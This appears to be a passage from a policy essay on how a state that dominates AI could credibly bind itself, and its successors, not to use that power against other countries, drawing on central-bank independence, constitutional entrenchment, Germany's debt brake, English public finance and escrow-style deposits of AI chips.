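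Several people have proposed bodies with some of these powers, usually to prevent accidents and reckless development. In September 2023 the US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body that would license and audit the developers of advanced models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had suggested an international authority for AI projects above a certain level of capability, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. They wanted individual countries to decide some questions, such as what an AI may say. A promise not to impose values on others is largely about that question, so their authority would have had little role in enforcing such a promise.

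Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further in 2023 and proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only organization allowed to develop advanced AI. This would constrain the government as well as the companies, but the leading state would have to give up its lead.

After *Slaughter*, a president could also dismiss the members of a purely American authority for refusing a request. The Supreme Court counted making binding rules, investigating businesses and suing them as executive power, and a body that licensed AI developers would have similar powers. Congress could not easily avoid this by giving the job to the Fed, because a footnote in *Trump v. Cook* warns that the Fed's protection may not cover new regulatory powers "attenuated from monetary policy". The justices left open whether Congress may protect officials from dismissal if they hold no executive power.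 A body that only inspected and reported might qualify, but it could not refuse anyone permission to use a model.

### Where the comparison with money breaks down

Statisticians publish an inflation rate every month, and shoppers can roughly check it against the prices they pay. Walsh's contract depends on such a number, and people need one to decide whether to trust Rogoff's banker. There is no agreed measure of how far one country is imposing its values on another. An authority could count chips and record who used which model, but these figures would not show whether a history lesson was slanted. Inspectors could ask the AI the same questions at home and abroad and compare the answers, but they would still have to decide which differences were legitimate, since a neighbouring country may have asked for its own version. If the authority refused a secret request, foreigners would never hear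 of it, so the refusal would give them no more reason to trust the authority.

A country can also replace a central bank it has closed. Congress let the first Bank of the United States close in 1811 and, after a period of financial chaos, chartered a second five years later. Andrew Jackson vetoed the second bank's renewal in 1832, largely because he could not control it, and after further panics Congress created the Federal Reserve in 1913. Americans suffered badly during those gaps but could still rebuild what they had lost, whereas a country that has fallen under another's lasting control may not be able to.

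An AI authority might need to be more reliable than a central bank. *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a central bank that makes the best possible plan but has a fixed chance of abandoning it in each period, which the public knows. It finds that a modest amount of credibility secures most of the benefit of full commitment. But a central bank can make a new plan after each lapse, and an AI authority might not be able to. If the authority had even a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance that it had failed at some point would exceed 20 per cent by the twenty-third year, which is more than the rival in the earlier examples would tolerate.

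Lohmann's override looks more dangerous for the same reason. A burst of inflation after an override does limited damage, whereas an emergency order to take control of a neighbour's systems might never end. It would be safer to let the government tighten the authority's restrictions at once but loosen them only after a long delay. Some real emergencies would then go badly, which is the drawback Rogoff identified.

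The biggest difference is that the government commands the soldiers and police who protect the authority. In *Why Nations Fail*, Acemoglu and Robinson describe a governor of Sierra Leone's central bank who criticised President Siaka Stevens's spending. Soon afterwards, killers threw him from the top floor of the bank's building. Lisa Cook kept her job because the White House obeyed a court order. Judges have no army, so they rely on officials who would refuse to carry out an illegal dismissal, and on a president who expects them to refuse.

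Unlike an independent central bank, advanced AI might make those officials less necessary, if it could do the work of the guards and clerks whose refusal now makes a seizure risky. The authority would be guarding those AI systems, so a president who seized them could need fewer people's consent for later actions. In Lohmann's terms, the cost of an override would fall as the AI improved, while the gain from one rose. An independent body would therefore be strongest in the early years of a lead, when the government still needed many people to carry out its orders, and weakest once the state was dominant.

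## Can a constitution or a statute bind later governments?

A president who wanted an AI pledge to outlast the current government could ask Congress to write it into law, but the next Congress could repeal that law by the same simple majority that passed it. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, reasoned that no parliament can bind a later one because each has equal authority. American courts adopted the same rule. An Ohio statute had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of its county, and when a later legislature moved the seat, the Supreme Court ruled in 1879 that the earlier statute could not prevent the move.

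A government that wants more than this needs entrenchment, which means making a rule harder to repeal than an ordinary law.

### Could Congress entrench a statute?

Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argued that courts and scholars should discard the rule against binding later legislatures. A statute might, for example, forbid the government to use AI to influence foreign elections and require a two-thirds vote in both houses to repeal the ban. A later legislature opposed to the ban could repeal the two-thirds requirement by a simple majority, then repeal the ban the same way. Posner and Vermeule would prevent this by requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal the requirement too.

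A hostile majority could still try to get round the statute without repealing it. If the statute banned bicycles in a park, to use Posner and Vermeule's example, the majority could redefine "bicycle" or fine police officers who ticket cyclists. Posner and Vermeule reply that judges deal with this kind of evasion under every constitution and tax law. But "influencing an election" is much vaguer than "riding a bicycle", and judges would seldom see the instructions a government gives its AI.

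Posner and Vermeule also point to sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date. They argue that if Congress may force its successors to vote to keep a law, it may also force them to find a larger majority to repeal one. The comparison seems weak, because a later majority can always renew an expired law but a bare majority cannot repeal an entrenched one. A bare majority could also impose a two-thirds requirement that it could not have met itself. Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) defended the traditional rule in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, and other scholars argued against Posner and Vermeule that the original meaning of the Constitution forbids entrenched statutes.

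One of Posner and Vermeule's examples resembles an AI pledge. A Congress that wants foreign adversaries to expect a strong military could station troops abroad, knowing that later governments would find it hard to bring them home. Or it could pass a large military budget that only a two-thirds vote can cut. Later majorities might dislike the budget less than the deployment. By the same reasoning, a later government might prefer an entrenched promise of restraint to a cruder way of binding it.

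But Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether judges should enforce an entrenched statute. Without judicial enforcement, the statute would depend on later legislators' respect for the law, which is not always reliable. England's Triennial Act of 1694 limited each parliament to three years, but in 1716 the sitting Parliament raised the limit to seven, extending its own term.

Congress can use its own procedures to make a law harder to repeal. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) mentions compulsory hearings, supermajorities at intermediate stages, and limits on when members may introduce a repeal. But each chamber controls its own rules. In 2013 and 2017, the Senate abolished the 60-vote requirement for ending debate on nominations by a simple majority vote.

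### What a constitution adds

A constitution, unlike a statute, can bind later legislatures because it sets the terms on which they hold power. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Sweden's parliament must pass an amendment twice, with a general election in between. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade any amendment for ten years.

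Supermajorities and delays protect a pledge against different dangers. A supermajority protects it from a type shift, as when a new president who wants to dominate other countries wins 55 per cent of the seats. It doesn't protect against a temptation that nearly everyone feels at once, but a delay can. The two ministers in the earlier example broke the pledge only because the gain had become immediate, so they would have kept it if their decision could only take effect a year later.

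Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, goes further. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects human dignity, the basic principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the division of the country into states with a share in making federal law. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that violates this clause, even if parliament passed it unanimously. But the Court has read the clause narrowly. In 1970 it upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that let the government tap telephones without telling the target or allowing an appeal to the courts. Article 146 also lets the German people replace the Basic Law. The United States has no comparable clause in practice, and *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that no rule in the US Constitution is beyond amendment.

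A rule can also last because people with power want to keep it. Levinson and Sachs (2015) contrast formal entrenchment with functional entrenchment, in which the winners of today's political fight change who will decide the next one. A party can redraw electoral districts, admit new states, change who may vote or immigrate, or move decisions to judges, agencies and international bodies. It can also create a group that would lose something if the rule were repealed. Franklin Roosevelt financed old-age pensions from workers' own contributions so that they would feel entitled to the money and later politicians would not dare to abolish the scheme. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks how constitutions themselves become entrenched against people who would like to change them, if they are only words on paper.

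A government could use this method to protect an AI pledge, for instance by making an industry's access to foreign minerals conditional on the pledge being kept. The industry would then have a reason to lobby against a breach. But a breach could also create supporters. Contractors earning billions from running a neighbour's broadcasting for the leading state's benefit, for example, would fight any president who wanted to end the arrangement.

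### Who holds the ropes?

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster explained self-binding through the story of Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards it and drowning. He had his crew tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax and ignore any order to release him. Elster saw constitutions similarly, as limits that people adopt when calm because they know they will later be tempted.

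By *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster had come to doubt much of this. People who write constitutions often want to bind their opponents and successors, and say little about binding themselves. Ulysses was kept tied up by sailors who could not hear the song, but a society has nobody outside it to enforce its constitution. The judges and soldiers who enforce it live in the same country as the president and may want the same conquest.

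If Elster's later view is right, an entrenched pledge should work better against a hostile successor than against a country whose people have changed their minds. It addresses type shifts, as long as the people with new aims remain too few to amend it, but does much less about time inconsistency.

### How long do constitutions last?

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, counted 792 constitutions that independent states had adopted since 1789. By 2006, states had replaced 518 of them and suspended another 82, which left 192 in force. The average lifespan was 17 years. Half had ended by age 18, and only 19 per cent survived to 50. Constitutions lasted 32 years on average in Western Europe, 12 in Latin America and 10 in Africa. Ginsburg and Melton later found that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had reached 100 years, according to The Local's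 *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

If half of constitutions disappear within 18 years, the risk of losing one averages about 3.8 per cent a year. A rival that would tolerate a 20 per cent cumulative risk, as in the earlier examples, would reach its limit in the sixth year. That annual rate would be far too high an estimate for the United States, whose constitution dates from 1789. China's present constitution, adopted in 1982, is its fourth since 1954.

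Elkins and his colleagues trace most replacements to an ambitious leader who finds the constitution in the way. They estimated that a constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70 per cent chance of surviving for 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend. A leader who can change the awkward clause has less reason to discard the whole document.

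A flexible constitution survives partly because governments can change what no longer suits them, and an AI pledge could easily be one of the things they change. But if drafters make the whole constitution rigid to protect the pledge, they increase the chance that a leader will throw out the constitution. A popular pledge might still carry over, because some clauses do outlive their constitution. Across 92 features that Elkins and colleagues recorded, new constitutions had a correlation of 0.53 with the ones they replaced.

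Difficult procedures may not even lead to fewer amendments. In *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014), Ginsburg and Melton compared the effect of a country's amendment rules with that of its "amendment culture", which they measured by how often it had amended its previous constitution. Amendment culture predicted amendments, but most of the rules did not. Higher voting thresholds were even associated with more frequent amendments.

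*Cultural Theories of Constitutional Amendments* challenges this result. Most democracies that adopt a new constitution keep the amendment procedure about as hard as before, so the old amendment rate may reflect the old rules rather than a culture. Ginsburg and Melton's statistical method also gave wrong estimates when tested on artificial data. With 100 observations, it estimated the effect of one rule at 0.1 when the true effect was 0.8, and it overstated the effect of past amendments as 0.98 instead of 0.8. The method could therefore make rules look irrelevant even if they mattered. This weakens Ginsburg and Melton's finding but doesn't show how much the rules matter.

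A comparison of Germany and the United States suggests that amendment rules explain at most part of how often a constitution changes. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* cites a ranking that puts both countries' constitutions among the hardest to amend. Yet Germany has amended its Basic Law more than 60 times since 1949, while the United States has amended its constitution only six times. Germany's large parties have often agreed on amendments, and they did so quickly in 2025.

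### Germany loosens its debt brake

Germany's public debt rose from about 20 to more than 60 per cent of national income in 40 years, according to a research note from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. In 2008, interest payments took 15 per cent of the federal budget. The two governing groups, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD), sponsored an amendment to put a limit on borrowing into the Basic Law, Germany's constitution (Bundestag, *Plenarprotokoll 16/225*, 2009). The Bundestag passed it on 29 May 2009 with 418 votes in favour, ten more than it needed, and 109 against. From 2016, the "debt brake" limited the federal deficit, adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35 per cent of national income, except in emergencies.

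The brake did restrain governments. In November 2023 the Constitutional Court struck down a plan to move 60 billion euros of unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund. The governing coalition could not agree how to fill the gaps in later budgets and collapsed a year later.

Friedrich Merz's CDU/CSU won the election of February 2025 and began talks with the SPD to form a government. The two sides wanted to borrow heavily for defence and infrastructure, which required another amendment, passed by a two-thirds majority. They took it to the outgoing Bundestag, where together with the Greens they had 31 votes more than they needed, Clean Energy Wire reported. In the new Bundestag, which would first meet on 25 March, the far-right Alternative for Germany and the Left Party would have enough seats between them to block any amendment.

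Members of the incoming parliament asked the Constitutional Court to stop the session. The Court dismissed their case as obviously unfounded (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2025). Adnkronos' *Germany, Constitutional Court, outgoing Bundestag can decide on spending package* (2025) explains that the old Bundestag keeps its mandate until the new one meets. On 18 March, the old Bundestag passed the amendment by 512 votes to 206, with 489 needed, according to the roll call in *Lockerung der Schuldenbremse* (2025). Three days later, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, approved it with 53 of its 69 votes, seven more than necessary, the broadcaster DW reported.

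Defence and some other security spending now counts towards the debt brake only up to 1 per cent of national income, so the government can borrow without limit for anything above that. The amendment also exempts a fund of up to 500 billion euros for infrastructure and climate protection and gives the states more room to borrow. The liberal FDP, the brake's most committed defender, had just lost all its seats. According to the Bundestag's summary of his speech, the party's Christian Dürr accused Merz of breaking his word and abolishing the brake in practice.

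The CDU/CSU and the SPD sponsored both amendments. The brake could stop either of them from borrowing freely, but not both together with the Greens, as Elster's later view would predict. Their reasons for the second amendment, above all Russia's invasion of Ukraine and new doubts about American protection, could not have been known in 2009, so the change was not purely a case of time inconsistency. A future government could give similar reasons for dropping an AI pledge.

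The two-thirds rule also gave the parties a reason to hurry, because they knew they would soon lose the votes they needed. Under Sweden's rule, they would have had to win a second vote in the new parliament, where they were a few seats short. An AI pledge would need the same protection against an outgoing government.

Reversing the amendment will also take a two-thirds majority. In another case, opponents of the amendment complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that borrowing on such a scale would itself constrain later generations, but the court refused to intervene.

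### Making a breach expensive

A government can also leave its successors free to break a promise but make them pay for it. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American regulators lacked the money to rescue all the failing savings banks, so they persuaded healthier ones to take over some of them. In return, they let the buyers count much of the resulting loss as an asset, called goodwill, toward their required capital. Congress ended this treatment in 1989, and regulators seized some of the banks that had relied on it.

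In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that the government had broken its contracts and owed the banks damages. Congress remained free to change banking law, but it could not make the banks bear the cost. Glendale Federal, one of the three banks in the case, did not secure its damages of about $381 million until 2004, 15 years after Congress changed the law.

A leading state could sign contracts like these with its neighbour's hospitals and broadcasters, promising a fixed sum if inspectors found that its AI was favouring a political party. In the earlier signalling game, this would add to *m*, the penalty for a breach. In the US, the promise would have to be an ordinary contract, because the Court of Federal Claims, which hears such claims, generally has no power over those that depend on a treaty. A later Congress could also withdraw the government's consent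 to such lawsuits, and a fixed sum would deter a state less as AI made it richer.

### The law against leaving NATO

In December 2023 Congress tried to bind future presidents. Section 1250A of that year's defence authorisation act forbids a president to withdraw the United States from the North Atlantic Treaty without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. It also bans spending on a withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to Congress. Its main sponsors were Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican who later became President Trump's secretary of state.

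The statute on leaving NATO remains in force, but no court has ruled on whether it is valid. In 2020 the Justice Department advised that Congress could not require a president to notify it before leaving a treaty, and a president who wanted to leave NATO would probably use the same argument. The statute does not say who could sue to stop a withdrawal.

Congress can repeal a statute, so a statute does not bind a president and Congress who agree. It is still useful if presidents obey it, because a president can then no longer break a pledge alone. If Congress blocked half of the leaders who wanted to break a pledge, the 5 per cent risk at each succession in the earlier example would fall to 2.5 per cent, and the rival could tolerate eight successions instead of four.

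But a president can make NATO membership almost worthless without withdrawing. The treaty's mutual defence clause obliges each member to take only "such action as it deems necessary", so a president could bring American troops home and decline to fight. An AI pledge would be even easier to undermine, since a president could secretly break it while still repeating it in public.

### Rules for secret operations and weapons

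Patell and Guest propose several changes to American institutions that would make it harder for a president acting alone to exploit AI dominance. They don't expect any single change to be enough, but think several together might reassure a rival.

Patell and Guest would start with war powers. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and under the War Powers Resolution of 1973 a president who uses force without its approval must report within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. Presidents have avoided these limits by interpreting them narrowly. The Obama administration argued in 2011 that air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities", and the Trump administration argued in 2018 that strikes on Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. Patell and Guest want a law that requires the president to consult Congress before using force against another state.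 They warn that the wording matters. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week, so it might not have covered a brief attack by AI systems that involved no soldiers.

Covert action is closer to what smaller states have to fear. American law defines it as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. Secretly adjusting a neighbour's AI systems before an election fits this definition almost exactly. The United States therefore already has a legal procedure for approving such actions, which the pledge would forbid.

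Normally the president must tell the intelligence committees of Congress before a covert operation begins. But in "extraordinary circumstances" the president may tell only eight senior members, and can renew that restriction after 180 days. The president may also give no advance notice and inform the committees "in a timely fashion", which the law does not define. Patell and Guest note that these exceptions could keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest a fixed deadline, an end to the 180-day renewal, and notice to the armed services and foreign affairs committees when an operation could count as a use of force.

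These would be improvements, but the committees have no veto over a covert action, and their members cannot legally reveal what they learn. They might not object if they think the operation serves the country, and the neighbour would see none of this.

New weapons designed by AI would probably fall under special access programmes, which the Defense Department uses for its most closely guarded secrets. For some of these, the defence secretary can limit information to the two senior members of each relevant committee and two of their staff. Patell and Guest would forbid this for AI-derived weapons. They also want the department to declare that it would use such weapons only in response to aggression, and to include the official in charge of defence policy in talks with rivals. They admit that the reforms might make rivals fear that such weapons were coming.

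They propose strict limits on who inside the government may use AI models without safeguards that protect other countries' sovereignty, and audits whenever someone removes those safeguards. They also suggest appointing people with a record of restraint, which would help only until the next president replaced them.

### Who could go to court?

If Congress passed all of this and a later president ignored it, members of Congress could sue, but judges usually tell them to use their own powers instead. In 2000 a federal appeals court dismissed a case that 31 members of the House had brought over the bombing of Yugoslavia. Foreigners who sue have no more success. In 2010 the same court refused to hear a case brought by the owners of a medicine factory in Sudan that American missiles had destroyed in 1998, because the court would have had to judge whether the president's decision to attack was justified.

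Those owners knew what had happened to them, but victims of a secret operation would first have to prove that it had taken place. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who often spoke with foreigners abroad challenged a law that allowed surveillance of such people. The Supreme Court dismissed their case by five votes to four because they could not show that the government was intercepting their calls or certainly would. A broadcaster who suspected that a foreign government had altered its AI would face the same difficulty.

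Countries can decide to give foreigners better protection. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that its foreign intelligence service must respect the basic rights of foreigners abroad. Foreign journalists helped bring the case, and because they challenged the surveillance law itself, they did not need to prove that anyone had spied on them. In 2022 President Biden set up a review court inside the US Justice Department to hear Europeans' complaints about American surveillance. A special advocate with a security clearance represents the complainants' interests, but they never learn whether the government was watching them. A similar court could inspect the instructions officials give to AI systems abroad. Biden created the US court by executive order, so a later president could abolish it the same way.

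A court that agreed to hear a case might still be unable to stop the operation. Representative Elizabeth Holtzman and several air force officers sued to end the American bombing of Cambodia, and in July 1973 a federal judge ordered it to stop. An appeals court suspended the order. Justice William Douglas of the Supreme Court reinstated it on 4 August, but the other justices overruled him within hours.

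The bombing ended on 15 August, when Congress's ban on funding it took effect. The ban worked because the air force needed fuel and new bombs every day. Changing the instructions of AI systems that a neighbour already uses might cost almost nothing, which would leave Congress little funding to cut off.

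## Can a state give away the power to break its promise?

Congress's funding ban ended the bombing of Cambodia, which a court order had failed to stop, because the president needed the money. A rule is more likely to last if someone who wants it kept also controls something the government needs. So a government that wanted its AI pledge to outlast it would have to give others the means to prevent or punish a breach.

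### England's kings and their lenders

In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. A year later he paid the interest, kept the principal and demanded a renewal. Charles I later cut the rate to 8 per cent on his own authority, and the lenders did not get their money back until 1628. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) used loans like this one to explain why a king's reputation was too weak to protect his creditors. A king fighting a war that threatened his throne needed money most and cared much less about future loans, so he was most likely to default then.

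The revolution of 1688 replaced James II with William and Mary. Afterward, the king needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan or raise a new tax. He could no longer dismiss judges who displeased him, and he had much less income of his own. Parliament represented people with wealth to lose and had shown that it could remove a king. In return for a larger say, it voted enough taxes to pay for William's war against France. Parliament could not easily plunder lenders itself, because only the Crown could propose spending and the courts were independent of both.

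Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, roughly 40 per cent of national income. The government paid 14 per cent interest on its first long-term loans in the early 1690s and 3 per cent in the 1730s. North and Weingast concluded that lenders had come to believe the government's promises.

The interest rates are weak evidence for this. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, found that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution and moved together with Dutch ones. Britain also borrowed no more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Sussman's later paper, *The Financial Development of London in the 17th Century Revisited*, showed that the rates paid by London's government fell by 3.5 percentage points over the seventeenth century,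 mostly in step with Amsterdam's. The jump in debt is stronger evidence, although England was also fighting a much larger war and collecting more tax. Even if North and Weingast are right, investors took decades to reward the new arrangements fully, and a rival deciding whether to attack a data centre may not be able to wait that long.

Pincus and Robinson (2011), in *What Really Happened During the Glorious Revolution?*, agree that 1688 was a turning point but dispute the explanation. They note that the settlement had very few new rules. The Declaration of Rights said only that parliaments ought to meet frequently. A statute from the reign of Edward III, more than three centuries earlier, had already called for one every year. Parliament had also audited royal spending before. Pincus and Robinson argue that the change was in Parliament's ability to enforce existing laws. Parliament has met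 every year since 1689, and its sessions soon averaged 112 days, almost twice as long as before. One reason was that from 1690 it granted the king most of his income for a few years at a time instead of for life.

Pincus and Robinson also doubt that credible promises explain the revolution's economic effects. They give more weight to the new party governments and their plans for modernisation. But their evidence supports the argument about power. For centuries, kings could ignore a rule requiring annual parliaments, but they had to follow it once they needed Parliament's money every year.

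Irish Catholics did much worse under the same king than the government's lenders, who had friends in Parliament. In October 1691 the last Irish army fighting for James II surrendered at Limerick on terms that promised Catholics some religious freedom. Most of its soldiers left for France, so the Catholics had no army when Ireland's Protestant parliament began passing new laws against them in 1695. When that parliament ratified the treaty in 1697, it left out the promise of religious freedom.

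### Why the rich gave poorer people the vote

A threat of revolt can force a ruling class to make concessions, but the threat may soon pass, and the rulers can then break their promises. Acemoglu and Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that this is why European elites gave poorer men the vote instead of only promising them money.

In their model, a rich minority governs and a poor majority can overthrow it only in certain years, when conditions favour a revolt. In those years the rich will pay to prevent one. In quiet years they pay nothing, whatever they promised. Suppose the rich can pay the poor 10 a year, a revolution is worth 50 to the poor, and the discount factor is 0.9 (the numbers are invented). If *q* is the chance that any later year will favour a revolt, a promise of payments is worth

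10 + 90*q*

With *q* at 0.1, the promise of payments is worth 19, so the poor revolt. If they get the vote, they can tax the rich every year, which is worth 100, so they have no reason to revolt. With *q* at 0.5, the promise is worth 55, and the rich can keep power. So a group that can often threaten its rulers may settle for money, while one that rarely can needs a share of power. Acemoglu and Robinson also allowed for reputation by letting each side respond to the other's past behavior. This let the rich keep power in more cases, but not when threats were rare enough.

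The British record fits reasonably well. Riots spread through the countryside in 1830, and the reform introduced by the prime minister, Earl Grey, became law in 1832. He told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further, but the country was calmer and the House of Commons saw no need. After an economic slump and riots in Hyde Park in 1866, Parliament passed the second Reform Act, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Germany had the largest socialist party in Europe, so its rulers faced a more constant threat. They built a welfare state and kept real power until 1919.

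Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and competition between parties also played a part. Their model assumes that nobody can take the vote away, but France took it from 2.8 million men in 1850, soon after giving it to all men. A share of power also does not guarantee that people will get what they wanted it for. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues later found, in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, that democracy does not always reduce inequality after tax.

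A rival of a state that will soon dominate AI is like the poor when *q* is close to zero, because it can threaten the leading state now but may never be able to again. Generous treatment this year should therefore reassure the rival very little, and it has good reason to ask for some control over the leading state's AI instead.

### Do leading states tie themselves down?

In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry asked why some countries that win a great war limit their own power, when they could often dictate terms to everyone else. He argued that a winner expects its lead to shrink and wants an order that will still serve it afterwards. Weaker states will accept such an order if it protects them from domination. The winner therefore joins institutions that give weaker states a regular say and make its behaviour easier to predict.

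Ikenberry found that the leading victors of three great wars went further each time in using institutions to limit their own power. In 1815 Britain and its allies agreed to consult one another at regular congresses. In 1919 Woodrow Wilson proposed the League of Nations, though the US Senate refused to join. After 1945 the United States helped create the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and NATO. Ikenberry thought democracy made these commitments more believable, because allies could watch American politics and lobby in Washington.

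His critics doubt that institutions restrained the United States when it mattered. John Mearsheimer had already argued in the 1990s that institutions mostly reflect the interests of powerful states and have little influence of their own. Randall Schweller, reviewing *After Victory* in 2001, thought the Soviet threat explained American cooperation with allies after 1945 better than any wish to be bound. In 1971 President Nixon ended the dollar's link to gold, the basis of the post-war monetary system, without consulting the other members. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Security Council's authorisation. It did need Turkey's permission to attack from Turkish territory, but when Turkey's parliament refused, the army invaded by another route.

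Ikenberry himself warned in 2017 that the most powerful state had begun to sabotage the order it created. Others have gone further since Donald Trump returned to office in 2025. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had long defended institutions, wrote that year that Trump's use of trade as a weapon was destroying sources of American influence that depend on other countries' trust. At Davos in January 2026, Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, called the change a rupture. He added that countries like his had always known the story of a rules-based order was partly false, because the strongest states exempted themselves when it suited them.

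The critics seem right that the United States kept the power to leave. The institutions gave it more to lose by leaving, which probably prevented some breaches, but no foreign parliament controlled the US army's budget. Ikenberry's reasoning also gives a dominant AI state less incentive to restrain itself if it expects its lead to last, because it has no weaker future to prepare for.

Some European states gave up more. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours agreed to place their coal and steel industries under a common authority. Robert Schuman, the French foreign minister who proposed it, wanted to make war between France and Germany "materially impossible", since neither could rearm without coal and steel. Because West Germany was still under occupation, it did not yet have the strength it agreed to limit.

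### Chips that another country can destroy

A leading AI state could put its chips where others can reach them. Patell and Guest discuss this as a form of escrow, where a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps a promise. Like the penalties in the earlier signalling game, the deposit must be worth at least as much as the state would gain by exploiting its dominance (60 in that example).

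If the state gets its deposit back on a fixed date, an aggressive government can wait until then to break the pledge. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a deposit that the state never takes back but can still use. The state could house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and run them remotely. If it broke its pledge, the host could seize or destroy them. Another option is to return the deposit only long after the state reaches some agreed level of AI, which would give its rivals time to catch up.

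It is hard to set the size of the deposit because any fixed sum matters less as AI makes the state richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or using things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. The deposit must also be larger if the host might not act. With a 70 per cent chance of action, a deposit of 60 deters only as much as 42 would if action were certain, so the state would have to put up about 86 to get the full effect of 60. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so the state would have to keep replacing them, but if a government stopped sending new ones, that would be a warning sign.

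Russia had something like a deposit abroad when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its central bank kept roughly $300 billion in countries that froze the money within days of the invasion. The risk of a freeze had not deterred Russia, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody could have predicted it. A deposit would probably deter better if everyone knew the terms in advance. The countries holding the money also hesitated, freezing it without confiscating it. In December 2025, the European Union decided to borrow to support Ukraine instead of using the Russian assets it held.

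A dominant state might also take its chips back by force. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it saw an attack on anyone, so the aggressor would have to strike its victim and the host at the same time. This is harder than striking the victim alone, but a state with AI dominance may be able to do it. The deposit would not protect against a breach that the host never noticed. The dominant state would also have to trust the host, which could seize the chips on a false accusation or try to steal the models running on them.

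### Weapons that only defend

A state could also try to build weapons that cannot attack. The engineer Eric Drexler described "active shields" in the 1980s, and Patell and Guest apply the idea to weapons designed with AI. Such a shield would fire only after its sensors detected an attack. Governments already put locks on nuclear weapons so that no soldier can fire one without authorisation, but an active shield would have to restrain the government that owns it.

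Rivals would need to inspect the weapons and make sure that nobody had altered them. The weapons would also have to make up most of the state's arsenal, or it could attack with the rest. The hardest task may be deciding what counts as an attack. The owner might feed a shield false data to make it fire first, while an enemy might trick it into staying locked. Each side would argue for a definition that it secretly knew how to fool. A simpler rule might work better, such as having a missile disable itself when it enters a rival's airspace. The missile would then only have to detect its own location, although someone could still try to falsify that.

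Even a purely defensive weapon can help an aggressor. A state with the near-perfect missile defence Fearon described could attack more safely with its other weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on missile defences in 1972 partly for this reason. Defensive weapons would also do nothing for a smaller state whose schools and broadcasters run on the leader's AI, because the leader could influence them without using a weapon.

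### Penalties nobody has to order

When a powerful state breaks a promise, other governments may find reasons not to punish it. The UN resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to prevent this by making the penalty the default, a mechanism diplomats called "snapback". Any participant could report a serious breach to the Security Council. Thirty days later the old UN sanctions would return, unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so ensure that the sanctions returned, whereas a veto normally lets a member shield its allies from penalties.

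Britain, France and Germany triggered the "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. A Security Council resolution to continue sanctions relief failed on 19 September with only four votes in favour, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month. Russia and China had voted for the resolution but could not block the sanctions' return. They called the move invalid and said they would not recognise the sanctions. The sanctions had returned automatically, but governments still had to enforce them. The United States had tried the same procedure in 2020, and most of the Council rejected the attempt because it had already left the nuclear agreement.

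A similar rule for an AI pledge could stop a leading state from vetoing its own punishment. If inspectors reported a breach, other countries' chip exports to that state would end after thirty days unless a large majority voted to continue them. But the exporters might not comply, and a dominant state might no longer need their chips.

Patell and Guest consider penalties that machines would carry out. A switch might cut the power to the leading state's military data centres if sensors detected that it had launched a first strike. No government would need the courage to impose the penalty, but the switch could be dangerous if the sensors were wrong. An enemy could fake evidence of a first strike to shut down the state's defences just before attacking. A human override would reduce that risk, but the leading state might find a way to use it to escape the penalty. Locking the data centres for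 a few months instead of destroying them would make mistakes less harmful, but it would also weaken the penalty for cheating.

In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä adds that simple automatic devices cannot represent most useful agreements. These devices respond badly to surprises, as false alarms in nuclear warning systems have shown, and a clever party can arrange events so that they never trigger.

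### Can an AI keep the promise for the state?

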